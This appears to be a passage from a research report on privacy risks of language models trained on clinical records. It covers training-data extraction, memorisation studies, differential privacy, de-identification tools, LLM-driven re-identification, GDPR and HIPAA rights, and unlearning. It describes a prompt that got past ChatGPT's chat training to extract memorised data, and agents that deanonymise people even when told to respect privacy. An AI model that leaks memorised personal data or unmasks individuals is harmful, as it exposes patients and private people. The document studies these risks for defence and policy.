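Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, showed that training data can be extracted from a large model trained in the ordinary way. They had OpenAI's GPT-2 generate 600,000 pieces of text, inspected 1,800 that looked copied, and found that 604 reproduced training text word for word. Excluding news stories, 46 of these passages named individuals and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private people. The researchers had no access to the training set and were not looking for anyone in particular. Some of the text they extracted had already disappeared from the web, so if the woman who wrote about her hepatitis in 2014 deleted her post, a model trained before the deletion could still contain it.

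The 2022 study by Carlini and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave GPT-Neo models the openings of passages from their public training set and checked whether each model produced the next 50 tokens exactly. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, had memorised at least 1% of its training set. To find what affects the rate, they also tested a sample with many repeated passages. In that sample, a model with ten times as many parameters completed 19 percentage points more passages. The largest model completed 33% of them from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450. The models could occasionally reproduce passages that occurred only a few times in the training set. A GPT-2 model trained on different data completed about 6% of the same passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so guessing explains little of the result.

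ChatGPT at first seemed much safer. When Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tried the earlier method on it in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to long copied passages. They then found an unusual prompt that made it drop its chat style and emit training text about 150 times as often. They recovered more than 10,000 different passages for $200, the figure that Hamburg's commissioner later objected to. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained some that the model had memorised. The prompt did not work on the other commercial models they tried. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing.

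### Repetition and deduplication

Models memorise repeated text more readily, so developers remove duplicates before training, but altered copies of a passage also add to memorisation, which limits how much this helps. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) added artificial passages of 100 tokens, along with altered copies of each, to the training data of four models, including Google's Gemma-2B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. They used membership inference to measure how strongly each model had memorised the original passages. An altered copy with ten tokens replaced contributed 60% to 65% as much to memorisation as an exact copy, depending on the model. A copy with half the tokens replaced contributed 13% to 19% as much.

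They also searched SlimPajama, a large training set from which its makers had already removed duplicate documents. On average, a passage with 1,000 exact copies had about 3,000 more with roughly a tenth of the tokens changed. Hospital notes probably contain many such near-copies too, since doctors often copy the previous day's note and update a few values. Software that deletes only exact duplicates would keep every version. A hospital could reduce the repetition by training on one discharge letter per stay instead of the daily notes.

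### Models trained on hospital records

In an early clinical test, *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) found little leakage. BERT is a model that fills in missing words and is poorly suited to writing text. The researchers trained it on notes from MIMIC-III, a de-identified research database of intensive care patients, after giving each patient an invented name. The attacker knew the names of 27,906 patients and tried to get their diagnoses from the model. The attack had an AUC of 0.61, while ranking diagnoses by how common they were had an AUC of 0.93. Putting the patient's name in every sentence of the training notes barely improved the attack.

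A second attack made BERT generate text. When a generated sentence contained both a patient's name and a condition, the patient had that condition 23.5% of the time, compared with 12.2% for a BERT model that had never been trained on the notes. Lehman and colleagues could not tell whether the model had memorised particular patients or only learned which conditions were common in the database. They warned that models built to generate text, such as GPT-2, might leak more.

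Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, tested models of that kind on real records. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama-3 to suggest diagnoses from 10,000 inpatient records of the Yale New Haven Health System, with names and dates left in. They assumed that an attacker has the beginning of a patient's record. Given the first 50 tokens, the model reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens of the rest for 2.3% of the records. Given the first 500, it did so for 28.2%. Before fine-tuning, the rates were 0% and 7.2%, so about a quarter of the 28.2% comes from text that is easy to predict.

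Li and colleagues confirmed 3,192 pieces of identifying information in 10,000 outputs: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The names can include doctors as well as patients, and someone who has the first page of a record may already know the patient's name. But a manual check of 200 outputs that overlapped with the records also found 98 sensitive details outside the usual identifiers, such as a history of substance use or a family trauma. The researchers did not try to find the most effective attack, so a stronger one might recover more.

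Fine-tuning also improved the accuracy of the model's first suggested diagnosis from 48.6% to 54.8%. Stopping training early doesn't avoid the trade-off between accuracy and memorisation, because in a related medical model memorisation had already risen substantially after three or four passes through the data, while diagnostic accuracy peaked at the seventh. Memorisation rose further in later passes, as accuracy fell.

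Other clinical models learn from coded events, such as diagnoses, medicines and laboratory results, in chronological order. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested EHRMamba2, which was trained on the hospital database MIMIC-IV. They varied what the attacker knew and tested whether the model would predict a sensitive diagnosis after they had removed the codes directly related to it. Given only a patient's age, the model never predicted one in at least 30% of its attempts, the threshold they had set. Given the first 50 codes of each record, it reached that threshold for mental illness in 202 patients and was correct for 72% of them.

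A correct prediction may come from ordinary medical reasoning rather than memorisation. In one case the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of certain immune cells, which is common in people with HIV. In another it predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old whose prompt included little except a history of falls. To separate the two explanations, the researchers changed the patient's age and treated a sharp change in the prediction as a sign of memorisation. That is weak evidence by itself, because the frequency of alcohol abuse varies with age. Their membership inference test found no significant difference between training patients and others, even with 1,024 tokens of each record.

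Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (*Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, 2026) dealt with this problem by comparing training patients with similar patients whose records they had kept out of training. Their model was trained on the coded records of 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients. Given up to 400 tokens of a record, it reconstructed the next 100 at most 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points better for training patients. The researchers also gave the best version of the model just enough of a record to single out a patient with depression. It generated the diagnosis in 16.4% of attempts for training patients and 16.8% for the patients kept out of training.

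They then trained a second model after attaching a random label, A or B, to each patient's record, so medical knowledge could not help the model guess the label. Its AUC was 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for the rest, which shows real but weak memorisation. A model that they deliberately overtrained on only 1,000 patients had an AUC of 1.000, so the test could detect strong memorisation.

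The Yale result is more relevant to the Ohio clinic, which wanted to fine-tune a model on 20,000 discharge letters. The clinic would also be using free text, relatively few records and probably a large model. Llama-3 has about 160 times as many parameters as the model that Stibbe and colleagues trained, so the low leakage they found may not hold for larger models.

If the clinic trained a model jointly with other hospitals through federated learning, the parameter updates it sent out could also reveal its training data. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* (Parampottupadam, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which six hospitals trained a small model on radiology reports and discharge summaries. The attacker ran the central server and secretly altered the model before distributing it, then recovered 31% to 44% of the 32-token pieces of text exactly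 from the updates. The researchers call this an upper limit, since the hospitals had no defences and did not check the model they received. A hospital that compared the model's size with the published version would notice the alteration.

The 2026 review offers a way to compare results like these, though it reports no experiments. Tonekaboni and colleagues rate a leak by what someone must already know to cause it and by how identifying or sensitive the revealed information is. Some of their scenarios involve no attacker. In one, a doctor starts typing a follow-up appointment and accepts a suggestion that contains another patient's name and telephone number.

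Such experiments can also affect whether data counts as de-identified under HIPAA. Removing the 18 identifiers is enough only if the organisation does not know that the remaining information could identify someone. If its tests show that a model reproduces records that someone could link to patients, the organisation may no longer meet that condition, though the law is unclear. This gives developers an incentive not to test their models.

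### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can depend on any one person's data. Let D be a training set and D′ the same set without one patient's records. M is the training procedure, which adds random noise and so can produce different models from the same data. S is any set of possible results, for example all the models that complete "Mrs Martin suffers from" with "hepatitis". The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair of training sets (in either order) and every S,

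Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If ε and δ were both zero, Mrs Martin's records would have no effect on the probability of any result. A larger ε allows her records more influence, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit set by ε fails. Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 10% chance that her records were in the training set of a cancer model. If δ is small enough to ignore, the table gives the highest probability the insurer could justify after examining the model.

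| ε | e^ε | Highest justified probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 11% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 23% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 69% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.7% |

The guarantee holds against any attack on the model, including ones not yet invented. But it covers only what Mrs Martin's own records add. If the model learns from other patients that people who take a certain medicine usually have hepatitis, anyone who knows she takes it can still infer that she probably has hepatitis.

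Differentially private training caps how far any one example can shift the parameters and then adds random noise. The protection a patient gets depends on what counts as one example. If the program protects each letter separately with an ε of 0.5, a patient with 20 letters may have an effective ε of 10. Hospitals can avoid this by grouping letters by patient number. Developers who train on web pages usually cannot, because nobody has labelled the pages by person, as Carlini and colleagues noted in 2020. According to the 2022 study, differential privacy also does not prevent a model from memorising text that occurs many times in the data.

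According to the 2020 study, the noise lengthens training and typically makes models less accurate, especially on rare cases. That would matter in medicine, where doctors may most want help with rare diseases. None of the clinical experiments described here used differential privacy in training, so they do not measure this loss of accuracy. Fine-tuning raised the Yale model's accuracy by 6.2 percentage points. If differential privacy lowered it by as much, the hospital would gain no accuracy from training on its patients' records.

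### Output filters

A filter checks a model's answer before the user sees it. It can easily block anything that looks like a telephone number, but it has more difficulty with an unusual medical history that contains no name. To recognise every patient's name, it would need a list of them, which the hospital would then have to protect. Tonekaboni and colleagues consider filters and safety training supplementary measures because repeated queries may get around them. In 2023, for example, ChatGPT's training as a chat assistant concealed most of what it had memorised until researchers found a prompt that got around this training.

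### Can a test show that the risk is "insignificant"?

Under the EDPB's test, a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extraction is insignificant for every person in the training data. One experiment can show that a model fails by recovering text about an identifiable person through means that someone is reasonably likely to use. Showing that a model passes is much harder. Suppose an auditor picks 3,000 of 228,508 training patients at random, attacks each record and recovers nothing. At the 95% confidence level, the attack could still succeed for up to about 0.1% of all the patients, or 230 people. The EDPB also warns that resisting one attack doesn't show that a model resists others.

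In the ChatGPT study, Nasr and colleagues took 1,000 long passages they had already extracted and gave ChatGPT the beginning of each in an ordinary prompt. It completed only 3.5% exactly, while a closely related model that was not set up for conversation completed 75%. Auditors who tested only the chat version would have concluded that it had memorised very little.

Carlini and colleagues concluded in 2022 that a proper audit of a large model probably requires prompting it with its own training data. Outsiders cannot do this if the developer keeps the data secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. A regulator would have to obtain the data or rely on the developer's tests. If it relies on the tests, it should ask whether they included a model known to leak, as the MIMIC-IV audit did. Differential privacy's guarantee also covers attacks that no one has tried, but the EDPB does not say what value of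 ε would count as insignificant.

However, the EDPB does not require proof that extraction is impossible. Good tests and strict access limits might be enough for a model that only a few employees can use. If anyone can download the model, a regulator may well want a mathematical guarantee as well as good tests, because the developer cannot withdraw the copies if a better attack appears.

Developers can object that attackers in laboratory experiments know far more than real ones. Someone who has the first 500 tokens of a patient's record, or controls the server in a federated project, probably has easier ways to get the rest. Carlini and colleagues agree that an attacker is unlikely to succeed in practice if extraction requires an exact prompt of 100 tokens. The objection is strong for the results on coded records, where models leaked data only when the attacker already knew 10 to 50 codes.

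The argument that an attacker must already know part of a record is weaker in other settings. Researchers extracted text from GPT-2 and ChatGPT without such knowledge. A former spouse, an employer or an insurer may have part of a medical file and want the rest. Hospital doctors type the beginnings of notes all day, and many notes begin in similar ways, so a doctor could accidentally prompt a model to reproduce text from another patient's note. The EDPB's test also covers unintentional disclosure, so a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own letters should also test it with the prompts its staff actually write.

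## Experiments on removing identities from clinical text and on restoring them

Removing patients' names from clinical notes before training prevents a model from memorising them. Vendors also have a legal reason to remove names, since they do not need each patient's authorisation to use de-identified data. Some researchers measure how many identifiers software finds in clinical notes, and others try to identify patients from notes without identifiers.

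### What counts as removing an identity

Section 164.514 of the Privacy Rule gives two methods of de-identification. Under Safe Harbor, a clinic removes 18 kinds of identifier that concern the patient or the patient's relatives, employers or household members, so a daughter's phone number has to go as well. The list includes names, email addresses, record numbers and most dates. John D. Cook's blog post *Safe Harbor ain’t gonna cut it* (2020) quotes the rule that only the year of a birth, admission or discharge may stay, and that ages over 89 must be grouped as 90 or older. A researcher often can't tell from such a file whether a heart failure patient came back after three days or three months. Locations may not be more precise than the first three digits of a ZIP code. According to *A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* (2018), this hampers public health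 research, but hospitals that follow a method set by law run less legal risk.

The last item on the list covers any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. The clinic must also have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify someone. In HHS's example, a clinic would have such knowledge if a record gave the patient's occupation as former president of the state university.

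Expert Determination replaces the list of identifiers with an expert's judgement that the risk of re-identification is very small. The expert must consider what an anticipated recipient could work out from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. HHS sets no numerical threshold for "very small". Because the judgement depends on the recipient, exact dates might be acceptable in a file for one vetted research team but not in a file that anyone can download.

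A limited data set omits names and other direct identifiers but may keep full dates, towns and ZIP codes. The data remain PHI, and the clinic may share them only for research, public health or health care operations, and only if the recipient promises in a data use agreement not to identify or contact the patients. Sharing data de-identified under Safe Harbor requires no such promise, even if the clinic sells the file.

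Removing a fixed list of identifiers is not enough to make data anonymous under the GDPR. HIPAA lets a clinic attach a code to each de-identified record so that it can find the patient again, as long as the clinic does not derive the code from patient information or reveal how to reverse it. The GDPR would treat such records as pseudonymised. If the Ohio clinic sells a Safe Harbor file to a start-up in Paris, HIPAA no longer covers the file, but by the reasoning in EDPS v SRB the GDPR applies to the start-up's copy if the start-up could reasonably identify some of the patients, for instance through a web search.

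### How well software finds identifiers

Researchers score de-identification tools on recall, the share of identifiers that the tool finds, and precision, the share of removed items that really were identifiers. A tool with low recall exposes patients' identities, and one with low precision deletes medical content. Older tools use fixed patterns and dictionaries, or models that developers trained on labelled notes. A large language model needs only written instructions, perhaps with a few examples.

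*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) compared eight language models with older tools on 100 children's cancer notes from a Texas hospital. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best overall, but 61 of its 211 misses were local identifiers, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital or the name of a building. HHS has warned that software can miss acronyms that only a few employees know. When the researchers named these kinds of identifiers in the prompt, the model missed 13 instead of 61. They wrote this prompt after studying errors on the same notes, so the improvement might be smaller elsewhere.

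The language models also removed 414 items that the human annotators had not marked. An expert checked 49 of them and found that all were identifiers. The researchers then corrected the labels in the ten notes with the most disagreement. Claude's measured recall on those notes with the basic prompt fell from 97.2% against the old labels to 84.7% against the corrected ones. Those ten notes are not typical, but a hospital that tests its software against incomplete labels will overestimate how safe the software is.

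Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, ran Google's open model Gemma 4 on a single workstation to avoid sending notes to an outside company. Burkin combined the model with fixed patterns and, in some versions, an older model trained on clinical notes. The test texts were nursing notes and discharge summaries from a Boston hospital, with invented identifiers replacing the real ones.

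*Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) compared software with two clinicians, who independently marked identifiers in records from a group of UK National Health Service (NHS) hospitals. Whenever the clinicians disagreed, one of them had overlooked a word. The best software, a Microsoft service, came close to the clinicians. GPT-4 did somewhat worse, but the researchers used a version from January 2024, and newer models would probably do better.

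| Test text | Tool | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's cancer notes (Palacios and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.6, basic prompt | 96.0% | 88.3% |
| | OpenMed PII, a trained model | 80.1% | 69.4% |
| | Fixed patterns only | 57.4% | 96.4% |
| Nursing notes (Burkin) | Gemma 4, patterns and a trained model | 98.9% | 54.3% |
| | Gemma 4 and patterns | 96.5% | 83.2% |
| | deid, a rule-based tool | 97.3% | 72.6% |
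| Discharge summaries (Burkin) | Gemma 4, patterns and a trained model | 95.3% | 95.9% |
| | Stanford/Penn, a trained model | 73.8% | 98.3% |
| | Philter, a rule-based tool | 99.4% | 72.5% |
| NHS records (Kuo and colleagues) | Clinician | 98.6% | 96.7% |
| | Microsoft Azure service | 95.0% | 92.8% |
| | GPT-4 with ten examples | 92.4% | 87.4% |

The researchers used different rules for counting hits, so scores can be compared only within the same test. Burkin, for example, counted an identifier as found if the tool removed any part of it.

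The older tools are still competitive on some texts. The rule-based tool deid matched the language model on the nursing notes, but its developers had built it on those notes. On synthetic search queries, its recall was only 85.9%. Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026), in *SHIELD*, saw a larger drop with a small model trained on Stanford notes that Google's Gemini had labelled. It found 79% of hospital names in other Stanford notes but 39% in an older collection from elsewhere. Even the large models found no more than 66% of locations. The type of document also matters. GPT-4's F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 0.949 on the NHS hospitals' general histopathology reports and 0.672 on their reports of bone and joint X-rays.

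De-identification software can also damage the record. In the NHS test, a small Llama model caught 99% of identifiers, but only 7.7% of what it removed was identifying, and the rest included diagnoses and symptoms. A small Gemma model from an earlier generation invented an injury, supposedly suffered a month before. A researcher who receives only the cleaned notes could not easily detect this. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), a survey of such tools, treats changes to clinically relevant facts as a problem that the usual scores do not capture.

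Asking the model to check its own work did not help. When Burkin showed Gemma the identifiers it had found and asked it to discard the false ones, it discarded about a quarter of the genuine ones. Palacios and colleagues tried 14 setups that used several models or several passes, and none had a higher F1 score than a single pass with a good prompt. Hospitals would probably gain more from listing their own abbreviations, buildings and pager formats.

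### What 99% recall means for a collection of notes

Suppose a tool finds 99% of identifiers and each note contains 20. If misses are independent, the probability that the tool removes every identifier from a note is 0.99^20, or about 82%. Out of 10,000 notes, about 1,800 would keep at least one identifier.

Real misses are not independent, since a tool that fails to recognise an unusual surname will probably miss it every time it appears in a note. The tool misses 2,000 of the 200,000 identifiers in the 10,000 notes. If each miss fell in a different note, 2,000 notes would keep an identifier, but if the tool missed every identifier in some notes and none in the rest, only 100 would. Burkin's discharge summaries contained about 59 identifiers each, and the Gemma version with the highest recall missed an average of 2.8 per summary. If those misses were independent, about 6% of the summaries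 would be free of identifiers. Burkin did not report the actual share.

An identifier left in a record does not always expose the patient. Of the 6,901 names in the NHS records, 31 belonged to patients and almost all the others to staff. HHS does not require clinics to remove the names of their own doctors and nurses. A hospital can also replace the identifiers it finds with realistic false ones, as Posada and colleagues did before releasing their notes. A reader who sees "Mrs Keller" in such a file cannot easily tell whether the name is false or a real one that the software missed.

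### Working out who the patient is

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, tested whether a language model can recover information that a de-identification tool has removed. They used Philter to strip identifying information from 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. They then trained BERT, a small model from 2018, to predict six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient lived in a richer or poorer area, and the year and month of the note. BERT predicted sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time. For borough, its AUC was 0.78 (0.5 is equivalent to guessing), compared with 0.83 for the original notes and 0.59 for the diagnosis alone.

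The researchers then searched a database for patients who matched the predictions and picked one at random. At best, this identified the right patient for 0.34% of notes, about 37 times the 0.0091% an attacker would get by always guessing the most common value of each trait.

Some of this success may come from identifiers that Philter left behind, since it missed 8.5% of them in Burkin's nursing notes. The attacker also has unusual resources: labelled notes to train on and a complete list of patients with the month of each visit and the type of insurance. Hospital employees may have such a list, but few outsiders do.

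Jiang and colleagues warn that a 0.34% risk would expose more than 800,000 of the 278 million Americans who live in cities. That calculation is doubtful. Their six traits allow 5,760 combinations, so about 48,000 people would share each combination on average, and picking one of them at random would almost never identify the right person. But a stronger model could use many more details than these six.

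An earlier experiment found a higher rate of re-identification. In *DIRI*, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) trained a model to match heart failure notes from Weill Cornell Medicine to patient profiles containing details such as birth dates and addresses. After the best of three tools had masked the identifying details it recognised, the model still matched 9% of notes to the right patient among several thousand. The researchers had chosen notes rich in identifying details, and the tool may have missed some of those details.

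Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested re-identification on online posts rather than clinical text, and without a hospital database. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and user names, summarised each person's posts, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 people, wrongly named 25 and gave no answer for the others, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person.

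Another experiment tested how the size of the pool affects the result. Language models started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for each person's forum account among 1,000 to 89,000 others. The system was set to answer only when it was confident enough for 90% of its matches to be correct. As the pool grew from 1,000 to 89,000 accounts, the share of people it found fell only from 68.3% to 55.2%. An older statistical method, adapted from a well-known attack on film ratings published by Netflix, found 0.1%.

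Re-identification also depends on the amount of text. The same researchers split film fans' Reddit comments into two sets and tried to match the users across them. They matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both sets, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A patient with years of notes is probably easier to identify than one with a single X-ray report.

The researchers acknowledge that these rates probably overstate the danger to the average person, since people who link their accounts to LinkedIn may not care much about anonymity. Interviews that Anthropic published after removing identifying details are a more realistic test. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), a researcher used ordinary prompts and web search to match scientists' descriptions of their projects to publications, and identified 6 of 24 scientists. Lermen and colleagues later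 identified 9 of 33. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, examined all 1,250 interviews, including those with people in other occupations, and verified 43 matches. Nobody outside Anthropic has the true names, so these counts rest on the researchers' judgement.

Wen and Li built a test with known answers. They collected public details about 822 people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit and had a model write an invented interview with each. The five best attackers named 47% to 48% of the people. The researchers then masked names, places and organisations in a sample of interviews that the attackers had already solved, and at least one attacker still identified the person in 85.3% of them. Instructing the attacking models to respect privacy cut accuracy much more, from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already found it during its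 search, so anyone with access to the search log could read it.

| Text | Who the attacker chose from | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital notes stripped by Philter (Jiang and colleagues) | About 17,000 test patients | 0.34% |
| Masked heart failure notes (Morris and colleagues) | Several thousand patients | 9% |
| Film comments on Reddit (Lermen and colleagues) | 9,781 users | 8.5% |
| LinkedIn profiles matched to forum accounts (Lermen and colleagues) | 1,000 accounts | 68.3% |
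| | 89,000 accounts | 55.2% |
| Summaries of forum posts (Lermen and colleagues) | Anyone on the web | 67% |
| Anthropic's real interviews (Wen and Li) | Anyone on the web | 3.4% |
| Invented interviews about real people (Wen and Li) | Anyone on the web | 47–48% |

### Is Safe Harbor out of date?

Jiang and colleagues argue that Safe Harbor was designed for tables, where a few columns create the risk of identification. Latanya Sweeney showed in 2000 that ZIP code, birth date and sex together single out about 87% of Americans, and Safe Harbor removes or coarsens the ZIP code and the birth date. Free text can reveal the same information indirectly. In the researchers' example, a note without a birth date or ZIP code says that the patient is pregnant and loves dressage, so a reader can infer that she is an adult woman who probably lives in a wealthy area. Better software would not solve this,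 because hiding the pregnancy would remove the medical content that makes the note useful.

Defenders of Safe Harbor can reply that these inferences identify nobody unless someone has a second source that names people and shares details with the notes, and a reason to compare the two. In *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) measured how much the second source matters by masking identifiers in 298 synthetic clinical notes and having software search background documents for the missing words. The search found 51.0% of the masked items in general patient records. With the other original notes added, some of them about the same patients, it found 88.2%. An attacker who already has a patient's other notes has little need to unmask this one, and Tonekaboni and colleagues observe that ordinary data breaches are often a simpler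 way to get such information than attacking a model.

This reply works well for a research file that stays in a hospital's own computing environment. It is weaker for files that hospitals sell or publish, because the second source may already be public. Palacios and colleagues cite a study of Washington State discharge records that contained no names or addresses. The study used news reports about accidents and illnesses to match 35 of 81 named patients to a single record each. The posts of the woman who wrote about her hepatitis on a forum under her own name in 2014 could also serve as the second source, if her hospital notes mention the same symptoms and treatment. Until recently, finding her would have taken a person hours. The forum experiments suggest that an agent could do it for a few dollars, although none of these studies tested this with real hospital notes and the open web.

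A clinic that knows of these studies can still rely on Safe Harbor, because HHS says that knowing about research on re-identification methods does not by itself give a clinic "actual knowledge." It can no longer do so if it learns something about its own data, for example that a particular patient's case was in the news.

Expert Determination can adapt more easily, since the expert can run such an attack on the file and consider who will receive it. But experts might disagree about whether 0.34% is "very small". The risk may be close to zero for a patient with a common illness and far higher for one with a rare disease and an unusual job, so an average is a poor guide to the risk for the patients most in danger.

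Jiang and colleagues want stricter access rules for riskier data, regular audits of recipients, and a statement telling patients that de-identification lowers the risk of being identified but does not remove it. The law firm Epstein Becker Green's *Erosion of Anonymity* advises clients to use data use agreements for de-identified data too. A contract cannot stop a determined thief, but it gives a legitimate company a strong reason not to look for names, and HIPAA already requires recipients of limited data sets to promise not to identify patients. Adding these agreements seems the easiest improvement to Safe Harbor, and clinics can do it without waiting for HHS.

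### Synthetic notes

A hospital could share invented notes instead of removing identities from real ones. How safe they are depends on where their content comes from. Charpentier and Lison's notes describe no real person, because a tool based on GPT-4 wrote them from the records of patients simulated by a program called Synthea.

Notes that stay closer to real patients would be more useful for research, but riskier. The AgentDoxx interviews were invented, and human judges could not tell them from real ones, yet the best attackers named almost half of the people whose details were used in them. This shows that invented text can identify someone, though the rate does not carry over to clinical notes, because all 822 people had web pages about themselves. If a model rewrites a real discharge letter as fiction but keeps the rare diagnosis, the patient's occupation and the order of the operations,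 the fictional letter may identify the patient as easily as a letter with the name removed.

A hospital can also train a model on its notes and use it to write synthetic ones, but the model may reproduce passages it has memorised. Jiang and colleagues see differentially private generation as a promising solution, and they want models trained on synthetic notes to undergo the same privacy checks as the original data. A vendor would also need its BAA to permit generating notes from patient records.

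Synthetic text also poorly predicts how a tool will perform on real records. The Stanford/Penn tool found 99.7% of identifiers in synthetic search queries but 73.8% in Burkin's discharge summaries. Even the second figure is partly based on invented names that Burkin inserted into real summaries. In *Guardians of the data*, a study of medical records in Brazilian Portuguese, a model trained for the task had the highest F1 score on synthetic data, but GPT-4o did better on real records.

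## Experiments on deleting or correcting one person's data

Both laws give people rights over data that can still identify them. The GDPR lets them ask for a copy, a correction or deletion, and object to some uses. HIPAA lets patients get a copy and request corrections. These rights are easy to apply to a named person's file, but a language model has no separate file for each person. Researchers have therefore tried to make trained models forget particular data, and have tested whether the data reappear.

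### The rights and their exceptions

*Rights of the data subjects*, on the Romanian regulator's website (dataprotection.ro), reprints the relevant GDPR articles. Article 15 lets a person ask whether a controller processes data about them. If it does, they can get a copy and learn the purposes of the processing, the recipients and whatever the controller knows about the source. Article 16 lets them have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed.

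Article 17 lists six grounds for erasure. Withdrawn consent, a successful objection under Article 21 and unlawful processing matter most for models. A controller may refuse if it needs the data for freedom of expression, a legal duty, public health, legal claims, or research that erasure would seriously impair. The article has no general exception for cost or technical difficulty. It mentions them only where a controller has published the data and must tell other controllers about the request.

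HIPAA's right of access covers the designated record set, the records a clinic uses to make decisions about a patient. J. J. Keller's *Access of individuals to protected health information* (2026) lists two exceptions, psychotherapy notes and information compiled for legal proceedings. Patients can also ask for an amendment. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Amendment of protected health information* (2020), the clinic has 60 days to answer and may extend that once by 30 days. It may refuse if the record is accurate and complete, or if another provider created it and is still available to amend it. If the clinic agrees, it attaches or links the correction to the record and keeps the original entry. If it refuses, the patient can have a statement of disagreement attached to the record.

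HIPAA gives patients no right to erasure, as the compliance vendor Compliancy Group's *European Union General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)* points out. Patients also have less right to know who receives their data. They can ask for a list of disclosures over the past six years, but the clinic may leave out those for treatment, payment and health care operations, so the Ohio patient may not learn from the list that her letter went to a model company. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, the patient in Lyon can ask who received the data.

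### Finding one person in a chart, a log and a model

Suppose the patient says the note about her drinking is wrong. The Lyon hospital corrects the chart if she is right, but it would refuse to erase the whole file because French law requires hospitals to keep patient files, generally for 20 years. The Ohio clinic appends a correction.

The retrieval store needs more care because it holds copies of passages from the chart, each with its embedding, and the hospital has to replace or delete both. If the hospital appends a correction, a search may return the old passage without it, so the software has to keep the two together. A log entry is easy to find and delete if the log records a patient number, but hard to find if it contains only free text.

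| Where the data sit | GDPR | HIPAA |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's chart | Access and correction; erasure usually blocked by the duty to keep records | Access; corrections appended; no erasure |
| Log entry | Access and erasure, if the controller can find the entry | Probably no rights unless the clinic uses the log for decisions about the patient |
| Retrieval store | Access, correction and erasure of the copied passages | Access and amendment if the clinic uses the store for such decisions |
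| Trained model | Disputed; depends on whether the model contains personal data | Probably no rights |

Even the training files are hard to search for one person's data, as a request to OpenAI showed. In June 2023 someone asked the company for all personal data about them that it had used to train any model, and later complained to the Dutch regulator. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI said its training data have no index of people. It could search for a verified identifier such as an email address, but this would not find every passage about the person. OpenAI searched for the complainant's email address and found nothing. It promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account. The complainant did not reply to the Commission's final letter, so the Commission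 treated the complaint as withdrawn and did not decide whether OpenAI's answer was sufficient.

OpenAI's difficulty in finding one person's data is partly real. A search for "Mia Müller" returns many women of that name, and some passages describe a person without naming her. Article 11 of the GDPR frees a controller from requests to delete or correct data if it can show that it cannot identify the person, unless the person supplies information that identifies them. The woman who wrote about her hepatitis on a forum in 2014 could supply the page's address and the text of her post. A developer that kept a list of its sources could then find the post. But deleting it from the training data would not change models already trained on it.

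### Ways to remove someone from a model

The surest way to remove a person's data from a model is to delete it from the training set and train a new model from scratch. This is often too expensive for today's models, according to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024). A developer could collect requests and retrain once for all of them, but the GDPR normally gives it one month to act on a request, or three in complex cases.

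Training in shards reduces the retraining needed to delete one person's data. A hospital could divide 20,000 discharge letters into 20 groups, keep each patient's letters in one group, fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each group and combine the copies' predictions. When a patient asks for erasure, the hospital retrains only one copy, which takes about 5% of the computation needed to retrain all 20. The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. If 20 patients in randomly chosen groups ask in the same month, the hospital has to retrain about 13 copies on average, since 20 × (1 − 0.95^20) ≈ 12.8. Each copy also learns from fewer letters, and the hospital has to run all 20 to get an answer. Developers have to divide the data before training because they cannot divide a finished model.

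Approximate unlearning changes the finished model instead. Ordinary training lowers the loss on each piece of text. A common unlearning method does the reverse for the text to forget, while protecting performance on a sample of other text. It minimises

−L(forget) + λ · L(retain)

where L is the average loss and λ sets how much weight the other text gets. Other methods scramble the model's internal representation of the text to forget, or train it to treat the old answers as ones to avoid.

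Output filters and instructions added to every prompt only suppress certain answers and leave the data in the parameters.

### What would count as success

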